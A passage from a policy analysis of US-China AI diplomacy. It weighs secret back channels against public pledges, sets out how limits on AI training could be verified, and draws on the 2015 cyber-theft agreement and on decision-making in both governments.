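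In a simplified version, suppose Beijing at first thinks Washington is equally likely to be normal or hostile, and that a normal Washington would always keep its word and would certainly hand over the software flaw. If a hostile Washington would hand it over half the time, receiving it raises Beijing's confidence that Washington is normal from 50 to 67 percent, which is just enough when *ℓ* = 1 but too little when *ℓ* = 4. If a hostile Washington would always hand it over, Beijing's confidence stays at 50 percent. A useful signal therefore has to require a sacrifice large enough to deter most hostile governments but small enough that honest ones will still make it.

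The model also requires both sides to prefer mutual restraint to being ahead. If one of them would rather be ahead, *g* is greater than 1 and the required confidence is more than 100 percent, so no message can produce restraint. Many American supporters of chip controls, and some Chinese officials, may prefer being ahead in AI generally, though probably not in AI that nobody can control.

In this model, private reassurance makes conflict less likely to start but doesn't shorten it. Even a small chance of leaks changes the results, because one leaked success can lead later generations to trust each other permanently, and one leaked failure can lead them to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better when the public would build on a single success, and that private channels are better otherwise. Bipartisan suspicion of China in Congress suggests that the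 public would not build on a single success in AI diplomacy, which favors private channels.

*Costly Concealment* (2022) uses another formal model to suggest that a government can reassure a rival by keeping up a cooperative public narrative, because hiding hostile plans behind one is a burden. Neither Washington nor Beijing keeps up such a narrative about AI. Chinese officials would receive a private assurance about testing in the same months as new chip controls and accusations of distillation, and those would affect how they interpreted it.

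### Which AI agreements need checking

Edelman says that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Relying on mutual interest works for agreements that neither side gains much by breaking. The possible AI agreements differ a good deal in how much a side would gain by breaking them.

| Agreement | How a government could cheat | What its rival could check without inspectors | Need for verification |
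|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Stay silent about an incident | Whether an incident it already knows about led to a call | Low |
| Shared testing methods | Keep back its best tests | Whether a method works, by trying it on its own models | Low |
| Human control of weapons | Change the software | Almost nothing | High, and hard to meet |
| Limits on training | Use hidden or scattered data centres | Large sites, power use and some chip purchases | Very high |

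If Beijing never reports an incident, Washington is no worse off than before the agreement, as long as it keeps monitoring for incidents itself. It may also learn of an unreported incident from the victim. False alerts are a bigger risk, since one government might invent an incident to see how the other responds. Sharing methods is safer than sharing incident reports because each side can test what it receives.

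A promise to keep weapons under human control is the hardest to verify. A drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for a person's approval, and a government could change the software the day after an inspection. So the leaders' pledges of 2024 and 2026 depend on each side's wish not to let a machine start a war.

Agreements to limit training need verification most. On 8 September Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China has doubts too. Shortly before the September talks, a post from its state broadcaster said that Washington must first prove that any rules bind American companies, and asked for investigations and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress points out that American companies already face some of this, including the coming audits in Illinois. A secret assurance from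 an envoy would not resolve either government's doubts.

### What anyone can see from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task of checking a limit on computing power into three parts: making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, tracking every new chip from the factory, and finding chips at undeclared sites. They think the first two are technically feasible, leaving aside legal and political obstacles. New chips are easier to track because production is so concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

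Hidden chips make a secret promise hard to verify. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, largely by its cooling equipment, but they may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite images, permits and company documents to find the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without saying which companies hold them. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency would do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips or more could still be in places nobody has identified.

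Breaking the secret six-month pause would take about 160,000 H100s. A single site of that size would use around 160 megawatts and be easy to see from space. A violator could instead split the run among sixteen linked sites of just under 10,000 chips each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such distributed training may make it hard to exempt even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips from monitoring. Cheating also becomes harder to detect each year, because better algorithms let a smaller run produce an equally capable model.

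Seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and an agreement would normally allow the second use. One idea is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, since large training runs need chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as promising and hard to fake, but with many drawbacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, including security features on the chips, taps on network cables and programmes for whistleblowers. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let its governing council switch chips off remotely if it could not verify what they were doing.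 The draft compares its methods to the International Atomic Energy Agency's round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites.

If neither side trusted such checks, states could turn off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm they were off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because the owners would lose all the income from running existing models. That would be a heavy loss for companies whose data centres cost billions of dollars.

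A long pause might also have to cover research, because better algorithms would otherwise soon allow dangerous training within the permitted amounts of computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on research, from search warrants to reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher thinks some may turn out to be undesirable.

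Nearly all the stronger verification methods are impossible in a secret agreement. Inspectors, cameras and devices on chips all need the cooperation of data-centre staff, who would ask what they were for. Whistleblowers can't help either, because an engineer can't report a breach of a promise that nobody has announced. That leaves satellites, spies and intercepted messages, which each government can use without asking the other. These could probably catch a very large training run at a single site, but would be much less likely to catch one spread over several sites or disguised as ordinary business. As a result, *d*, as defined earlier, would be too low for the threat of exposure to hold either government to the promise.

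### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

The closest precedent for a Chinese promise about a hidden technology came from an envoy's visit. On 9 September 2015 Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Communist Party's commission on law enforcement and the courts, began four days of meetings in Washington as Xi's special envoy to discuss cybersecurity before Xi's state visit later that month. He met the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, the FBI director, James Comey, and the national security adviser, Susan Rice. The talks were private but the channel was not secret, since the White House published its *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) on the day his visit ended.

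Washington had pressured Beijing for more than a year over Chinese hackers' theft of trade secrets. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on those who profit from such theft, and at the end of August The Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up a list of targets. Pacific Forum (2016) writes that officials timed this leak to force action before Xi's visit, and that Rice apparently gave a similar warning in Beijing. Meng's talks ended with an all-night session. Within days, according to Fortune (2015), anonymous officials were telling reporters that the two sides had reached "substantial agreement" and that sanctions would wait.

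On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up two working groups and a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) notes that China appeared to accept for the first time the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for companies. It also reports that some observers worried the agreement might not reflect the intentions of China's military, the People's Liberation Army.

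The American security company FireEye was tracking 72 hacker groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese state interests. Its monthly chart counts intrusions in progress, so a long one is counted in several months. These figures from the chart appear in Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and Goldsmith's *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016).

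| When | Active intrusions in a month | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | More than two years before the agreement |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | The month before the US charged the army officers |
| Autumn 2015 | Fewer than 10 | Around the time of the agreement |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 10 | Eight months after it |

The fall in Chinese hacking is real but began too early for the agreement to have caused most of it. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced the agreement. Hacking dropped further just before Xi's visit, perhaps to avoid embarrassing him. The data cover only what FireEye could detect, mostly on its customers' networks, so a hacker who became more careful would look like one who had stopped. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015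 and June 2016.

Explanations for the decline differ. According to MIT Technology Review, John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, credited the 2014 charges. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the deal, thinks that Xi was already bringing military hackers under central control and stopping officers from using state resources for private gain, and that American accusations helped him by revealing what some of those units were doing. Segal and Laskai add a less comforting possibility, that Beijing never meant to stop. It may have moved the work from noisy army units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, and offered Washington a promise about a change it was planning anyway.

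*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (Reuters, 2016) reported that American security executives thought China was keeping its word. But in the spring of 2018 the US Trade Representative's office claimed that China had broken the 2015 agreement (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency told Reuters that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since it was made. In December the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong with hacking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. It said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security and had reached clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged activity violated the 2015 commitment (*Deputy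 Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

Segal and Laskai also suggest that the hacking resumed because of the trade war, since Beijing had less to gain from keeping its promise once Washington was imposing tariffs and restricting Chinese investment. If so, the agreement worked as long as both sides wanted good relations. Its wording also gave Beijing room to gradually stop complying, because it covered only theft for commercial advantage. A hacker who steals from a company that makes both civilian and military equipment can claim to be serving national security.

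Washington could at least detect the breaches, because a theft leaves traces on the victim's network, where private companies like FireEye look for them. A forbidden training run in China would leave no traces on American computers. Washington could also accuse Beijing openly in 2018, because Xi had made the promise publicly in the White House Rose Garden. If Meng had made it in secret, American officials could have complained publicly only by revealing the deal, and Congress would have wanted to know what Obama had given Xi in return.

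## Whether China's centralised decision-making helps

Meng Jianzhu could bargain in Washington in 2015 because Xi had sent him directly, and an American envoy on AI might hope to negotiate with someone like him in Beijing. Xi can commit the ministries, the army and the leading companies with a single decision. But he has to find time to make that decision, and he depends on what his officials choose to tell him.

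### What one leader can settle

Supporters of a quiet approach to Xi could point to the 2014 climate deal. That spring Obama wrote privately to Xi, proposing that the two countries announce emissions targets together. A few officials on each side worked on the idea for about nine months, and in November the two presidents surprised most other governments by announcing the targets in Beijing. China promised for the first time that its emissions would stop rising, around 2030. Many provinces and state companies stood to lose from that promise, but Xi's approval was enough to overrule them. The talks were quiet but official, and they included the usual climate negotiators, whereas secrecy had shut the experts out of Kissinger's arms talks.

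According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the 2024 AI talks, like its past climate dialogues with Washington, as both a technical exchange and a way to steady the whole relationship.

Chinese officials probably disagree about chips as much as they once did about emissions. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that in May Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to around ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when the article came out. The American terms gave the US government a share of the revenue and routed the chips through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Companies that train models want the chips now, while officials who are building up China's own chip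 industry want those companies to buy Chinese chips. An envoy who offered better chips in return for safety tests would need an answer from someone who can overrule both groups.

Xi can also change course quickly. In December 2022, China dropped most of its strict "zero-COVID" rules within a few weeks. But it had kept them for almost three years, which shows how long a policy can last when only one person can end it.

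Centralisation helps less with keeping secrets. The Chinese circle in 1971 was not especially small. *Mao's China and the Cold War* (2001), by the historian Chen Jian, describes how Mao asked four veteran marshals to study the strategic situation in 1969 and Zhou took the terms for Kissinger's visit to a Politburo meeting in May 1971. Chinese officials kept quiet anyway, but their discretion can't make up for leaks in Washington. In the earlier leak model, complete silence from Chinese officials would raise the chance of keeping the six-month pause secret only from about 3 percent to about 4 percent.

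Strict control does make Chinese statements easier to interpret, so Dakota Cary could treat Wang Lei's hint about hacking as a message from China's leadership. An American official who said something equally surprising might only be speaking without authorisation.

### Old friends and private letters

Beijing often sends messages through foreigners it already trusts. In July 2023 Xi received Kissinger at the guesthouse where Kissinger had met Zhou in 1971, and told him that China would never forget its "old friend". The Japan Times described the welcome as a tried tactic. Official talks had resumed after a freeze of several months but produced little agreement, so Xi turned to friendly figures outside the US government to convey China's view.

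On the same trip Kissinger met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had refused to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, in Singapore the month before. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted first. A White House spokesman, John Kirby, called it unfortunate that a private citizen could talk to the minister when the US government could not. The episode shows that Beijing will give a trusted visitor access to senior officials, but also that it used the visit to pressure the administration. Kissinger was no longer a leader's envoy, so nobody in Beijing could treat his words as an American offer.

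A private letter that Xi reportedly sent to India is closer to a secret back channel. Relations had been poor since a border clash in 2020 killed at least 24 soldiers. Bloomberg reported in August 2025, citing an Indian official, that Xi had written to India's president, Droupadi Murmu, in March to test whether relations could improve. Murmu's role is largely ceremonial, and the message went on to the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Xi reportedly expressed concern about any Indian deal with the United States that would harm China, and named a provincial official to steer the effort. Modi's government began to respond seriously in June. At the end of August Modi went to Tianjin, his first visit to China in seven years.

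The letter was probably only one cause of the thaw. The two governments had already agreed on border patrols in October 2024, and Modi and Xi had met that month in Russia. Trump's tariffs then gave India a strong reason to improve relations with other large economies. Still, the report suggests that Xi is willing to approach a rival privately and to choose an envoy with an unlikely job. The letter also stayed secret for about five months and did little harm when it came out, perhaps because it reportedly contained no concession.

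This approach could work for AI if both sides had someone suitable. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has signed international warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, and Xi sent him a personal letter in June 2024. The letter was about his work training scientists, so it doesn't show that Xi listens to him about safety, but it is the kind of connection an envoy would look for.

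Party bodies could also provide a back channel. The Communist Party's International Department, which handles its relations with foreign parties, hosted a dialogue in Beijing on 12 November 2026 with Americans from party politics, business and the strategic community, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Such a meeting offers good cover for a private conversation, but the department's recent history is less encouraging. Its former head, Liu Jianchao, visited the United States in early 2024, and many foreigners expected him to become foreign minister. In the summer of 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained him, and a new head took over that autumn.

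Li Shangfu disappeared from public view about a month after he met Kissinger, and lost his post in October 2023. The foreign minister, Qin Gang, had disappeared that June. An American envoy can't easily tell whether a Chinese contact will still be in office by the next meeting, and a contact who falls from power may have to explain to investigators every private conversation with a foreigner.

### A telephone in an empty room

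After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China's first response had been milder. On 3 February its foreign ministry expressed regret that what it called a civilian weather airship had strayed off course. At a fundraiser that June, Biden said Xi had been upset because he had not known the balloon was there, which Biden called embarrassing for a dictator. The foreign ministry called the remark absurd. If Biden was right, the officials who ran the balloon programme had not warned Xi in time about something that could wreck a visit by the US secretary of state. But Biden was speaking to donors, and the American government has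 not published evidence for his claim.

In May 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior official for Asia on Biden's National Security Council, said that on the couple of occasions when the United States had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. After the Belgrade bombing of 1999, Jiang Zemin, then China's president, did not speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. After the Hainan collision of 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent eleven days negotiating the American crew's release.

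These silences have at least two explanations. One is that Chinese officials will not speak to the Americans until the top leadership has chosen a position, so calls go unanswered in the meantime. Another is that Beijing stays silent on purpose. American officials who deal with the Chinese army often hear the argument that a hotline is like a seat belt for a reckless driver, because it would let the United States keep flying near China's coast at less risk. This argument does not fit the balloon incident well, because the intruder that time was Chinese.

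If Beijing leaves calls unanswered because it objects to American patrols, it may still answer one about a rogue AI model, which would threaten both countries. If calls go unanswered because officials are waiting for permission, an AI emergency would make the problem worse, because there would be less time to get an answer from Xi. One remedy would be for Xi to authorise duty officers in advance to confirm that they have received and understood a warning, and to ask technical questions, without saying what China will do. American duty officers would need similar instructions.

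Warnings also have to come up from Chinese companies, and the early weeks of COVID-19 are a discouraging precedent. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that as a local official he could release information only once authorised. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory whose model had escaped from a test might face the same problem, since a warning would have to pass through the company, the city and several ministries to reach Xi.

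Beijing has tried to force bad news upwards. Since November 2025 the Cyberspace Administration has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network security incidents within an hour, and most other operators within four hours. California gives AI developers 15 days, so on paper Xi's government could learn of a Chinese break-in long before Washington learned of an American one. But an operator may not know whether a model's strange behaviour counts as a network security incident, and it risks punishment if it reports one.

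### Jost on why leaders miscalculate

Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, has studied how the flow of information between Chinese leaders and their officials affects the outcome of crises. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost, 2023) distinguishes three ways of organising national security advice.

- In an integrated system, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers all report to the leader and can challenge each other's claims in front of him.
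- In a fragmented system, the leader largely shuts these agencies out of his decisions, so he hears little from them.
- In a siloed system, the agencies report to the leader separately and can't check what the others have told him.

Integrated advice makes miscalculation less likely because the leader gets more information and because officials are more careful when they expect a rival to contradict them. Leaders in fragmented or siloed systems are more likely to start or mishandle a crisis on false assumptions.

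Jost's book classifies crises as successes or failures by whether the leader got what he wanted without unacceptable losses. Three Chinese cases illustrate the argument.

| Crisis | What happened | How Jost classes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of an invasion from Taiwan, 1962 | China massed troops on the coast. At the Warsaw ambassadors' talks, the Americans said they would not support an attack, and the crisis passed | Success |
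| War with Vietnam, 1979 | Deng sent an army to punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia. It withdrew within about a month after heavy losses, and Vietnam stayed in Cambodia | Failure |
| Collision near Hainan, 2001 | The Chinese military blamed the slower American plane, and the government adopted its account | Failure |

The Hainan case is a good example of a silo, because the foreign ministry had to defend the military's story in public with no means of its own to check it. The 1962 case also shows that a Chinese leader can believe a reassurance sent through an ordinary diplomatic channel.

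Many leaders do without integrated advice despite its apparent advantages. Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, argues that the institutions that inform a leader best also give officials the power to punish him, because officials who meet, share information and know what the leader was told can organise against him. A leader who fears his colleagues may therefore prefer to be less well informed. In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, an interview about the book, Jost discusses the siloed institutions around Xi and describes leaders gradually cutting themselves off from their own sources of information.

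Jost's argument may not apply as well to AI, because he studies armed crises and negotiators usually have more time to correct an error. Documents on Xi's decisions are closed, so judgements about how advice reaches him rest on much thinner evidence than those about Mao. Insecurity at home may also lead a leader both to break up his advisory bodies and to pick fights, in which case the design of those bodies would explain less than it appears to. However, Jost tests the argument statistically and on cases from other countries, including the American war in Vietnam and the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan.

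The theory is a problem for supporters of a secret back channel, because such a channel deliberately creates a silo. In the arms talks, nobody was in a position to catch Kissinger's mistake about submarine missiles. If a channel on AI linked Xi and Trump through two envoys, neither leader would have specialists to tell him that the other side's offer was worthless, or that his own envoy had misunderstood it.

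### Who has spoken for China on AI

China has changed its negotiators since the first AI talks. In 2024, according to Geopolitechs, Beijing gave the lead to the diplomats who handle relations with North America, and the agencies that usually deal with AI governance attended in support. In September 2026, the vice premier who runs trade talks took over the lead.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
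|---|---|---|
| Chinese lead | The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Other Chinese bodies | The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration | The Commerce Ministry's trade negotiators |
| American lead | The National Security Council and the State Department | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
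| Announced follow-up | None with a date | Further contact through the trade talks |

He Lifeng far outranks the diplomats of 2024. He sits on the Politburo and has known Xi since they worked together in Xiamen in the 1980s. He also speaks to his American counterparts between summits. Xinhua reported that in a video call with Bessent and Greer on 6 November, he raised "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, and both sides agreed to keep using the trade talks under the two leaders' guidance.

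He Lifeng comes closest to having Zhou Enlai's access and authority. But Zhou had run China's foreign relations for two decades and, as premier, could give orders to almost any ministry. He Lifeng is an economic planner, and nothing in his career suggests that he could judge a proposal about testing a model for dangerous abilities. The technical ministries that attended the Geneva talks do not appear in the Chinese accounts of the September talks.

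Wang Yi, Sullivan's old counterpart, has the diplomatic experience, but his ministry seems to have lost responsibility for AI talks. Four days after the New York talks, the Commerce Ministry said that China would follow them up through the trade channel, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's Japanese service reported that on 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking to Washington about AI through the official dialogue, and stressed the central role of the United Nations. The two statements are compatible, but they put the same talks in different settings. Cai Qi, who runs the party office that manages Xi's documents and schedule, is probably closer to Xi than either man but has little experience of negotiating with Americans.

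The agenda also requires specialists. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, listed three subjects for November in a post that the financial site Wallstreetcn carried as *What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?*. The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. They would also bring more countries into the discussion. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time in September to discuss specifics.

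The post also quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could build trust and a framework with China first, while the federal government moved more slowly. Beijing is evidently still building contacts outside the White House. But an American state can't make a treaty, and a message sent through Sacramento would reach Trump only if someone there passed it on.

Chinese scholars who write about the talks give the leaders the main role and don't ask for a secret channel. Researchers at Fudan University write that AI now affects the strategic balance between the two countries, and that Xi and Trump are themselves deciding what to discuss and where the limits lie. The researchers expect technical consultations on one issue after another, with no sudden general easing of chip controls. They call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity, and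 think talks are valuable in themselves even though the conditions for broader cooperation are missing. Under this approach, Xi and Trump would set the limits and named officials would work out the details over months. An envoy could help set the limits, but Xi and Trump met three times between May and November 2026 and could discuss them themselves.

### Washington's small circle

American policy towards China now also rests on a few people. In a speech reported in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between the two countries. According to the Fudan article, Bessent has a role in AI partly because David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on the subject, left that post in March. In May 2025 Trump made his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, acting national security adviser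 as well, a combination of posts that only Kissinger had held before. He then cut the National Security Council's staff sharply.

Centralised decision-making makes a secret channel easier to set up. Nixon had to hide his talks from a large foreign policy bureaucracy with its own views, while Trump could rely on officials he has already put in charge. Trump also settles disputes much as Xi does. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had differed over chip restrictions. When reporters asked about it in November, Bessent replied that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", AsiaOne reports.

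Trump's first term provides a precedent. In early 2017 his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai, arranged the first meeting between Trump and Xi, at Trump's Florida estate. The New Yorker reported in 2018 that Kushner and Cui had sometimes met without any American specialist on China in the room, which alarmed officials who feared Kushner lacked the expertise for such talks. The FBI had also briefed Kushner about the danger of foreign influence. The summit was friendly, but the two countries began a trade war the next year.

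In Jost's terms, both governments now have some of the features that lead to miscalculation, and their weaknesses could reinforce each other. Suppose Xi asked He Lifeng whether American companies had lost control of a model, and He Lifeng asked Bessent. Bessent might not know, because the review of new models is voluntary. If Bessent confidently denied it, He Lifeng would have little reason to doubt him, and Xi might not hear from a Chinese engineer who had noticed something wrong. A larger meeting with specialists on both sides would be more likely to catch the error.

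Courts, Congress and the press can all obstruct an American president, so his envoy can promise less than a Chinese one. But reporters can also find out that his officials disagree, which lets Chinese officials learn how firm an American promise is. Americans have no comparable way to learn who in Beijing opposes a deal.

### When one of the leaders leaves

At the Shenzhen meeting Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng. Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. This warmth makes it easier for either man to raise a difficult subject, but it also makes any agreement between them depend on two people, aged 80 and 73.

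Trump must leave office on 20 January 2029, about 25 months from now. A fixed departure date weakens a secret promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good relations with Beijing are worth 1 point a month to a president while in office, and that breaking a secret promise would gain him 10 points but end those relations. He keeps his word with 25 months left, because he has 25 points to lose, but does better to break it with fewer than 10 months left.

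Beijing can work this out too, and would stop relying on the promise once 10 months remained. The president would then expect good relations to end at that point, so he would do better to break his word once fewer than 20 months remained. If Beijing expected that, the same reasoning would push the date back to 30 months, which has already passed, so in theory the promise is worthless from the start. Real leaders don't reason so strictly, and many presidents care about their reputation after they leave. The problem mostly disappears if the promise also matters to people who will stay, such as a party that hopes to keep the White House or officials who run a working hotline, but a secret promise has few such supporters.

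Trump may lose much of his freedom sooner. The Republicans lost heavily in November's midterm elections, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. They could hold hearings on chip licences or pass a bill restricting them, though Trump could veto it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the change in Washington's politics, new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the things analysts think will test the truce.

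The people behind the 1971 opening did not stay in power long either. Lin Biao, whose support Zhou had cited in his message to Nixon, died in a plane crash that September, after what the party called a failed coup. Nixon resigned in August 1974. Zhou died in January 1976 and Mao eight months later, and Kissinger left government in January 1977. The opening survived because the Soviet threat continued after they were gone, and because Nixon and Mao had made the new relationship public in 1972. But Carter's national security adviser still had to search the transcripts to find out what Nixon had privately promised about Taiwan.

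The 2014 climate deal is a less encouraging case. In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, which had grown partly out of the deal. China kept its target. Because the two presidents had published their promises, everyone could see which side had broken its promise, and American states and companies could say they would keep to the American goal anyway. If Trump and Xi agreed privately to limit some kind of AI training, a new US president might never hear of it, or might first learn of it from the Chinese ambassador.

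Xi has no set date for leaving office. China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and he has not named a successor. Even if he stays, the people around him are likely to change at the next party congress, in the autumn of 2027. He Lifeng and Wang Yi will both be over 70 by then, past the age at which senior officials have usually retired. If He Lifeng goes, the Americans will have to build a new relationship with whoever takes over the trade talks, and find out whether that person can speak for Xi about AI.
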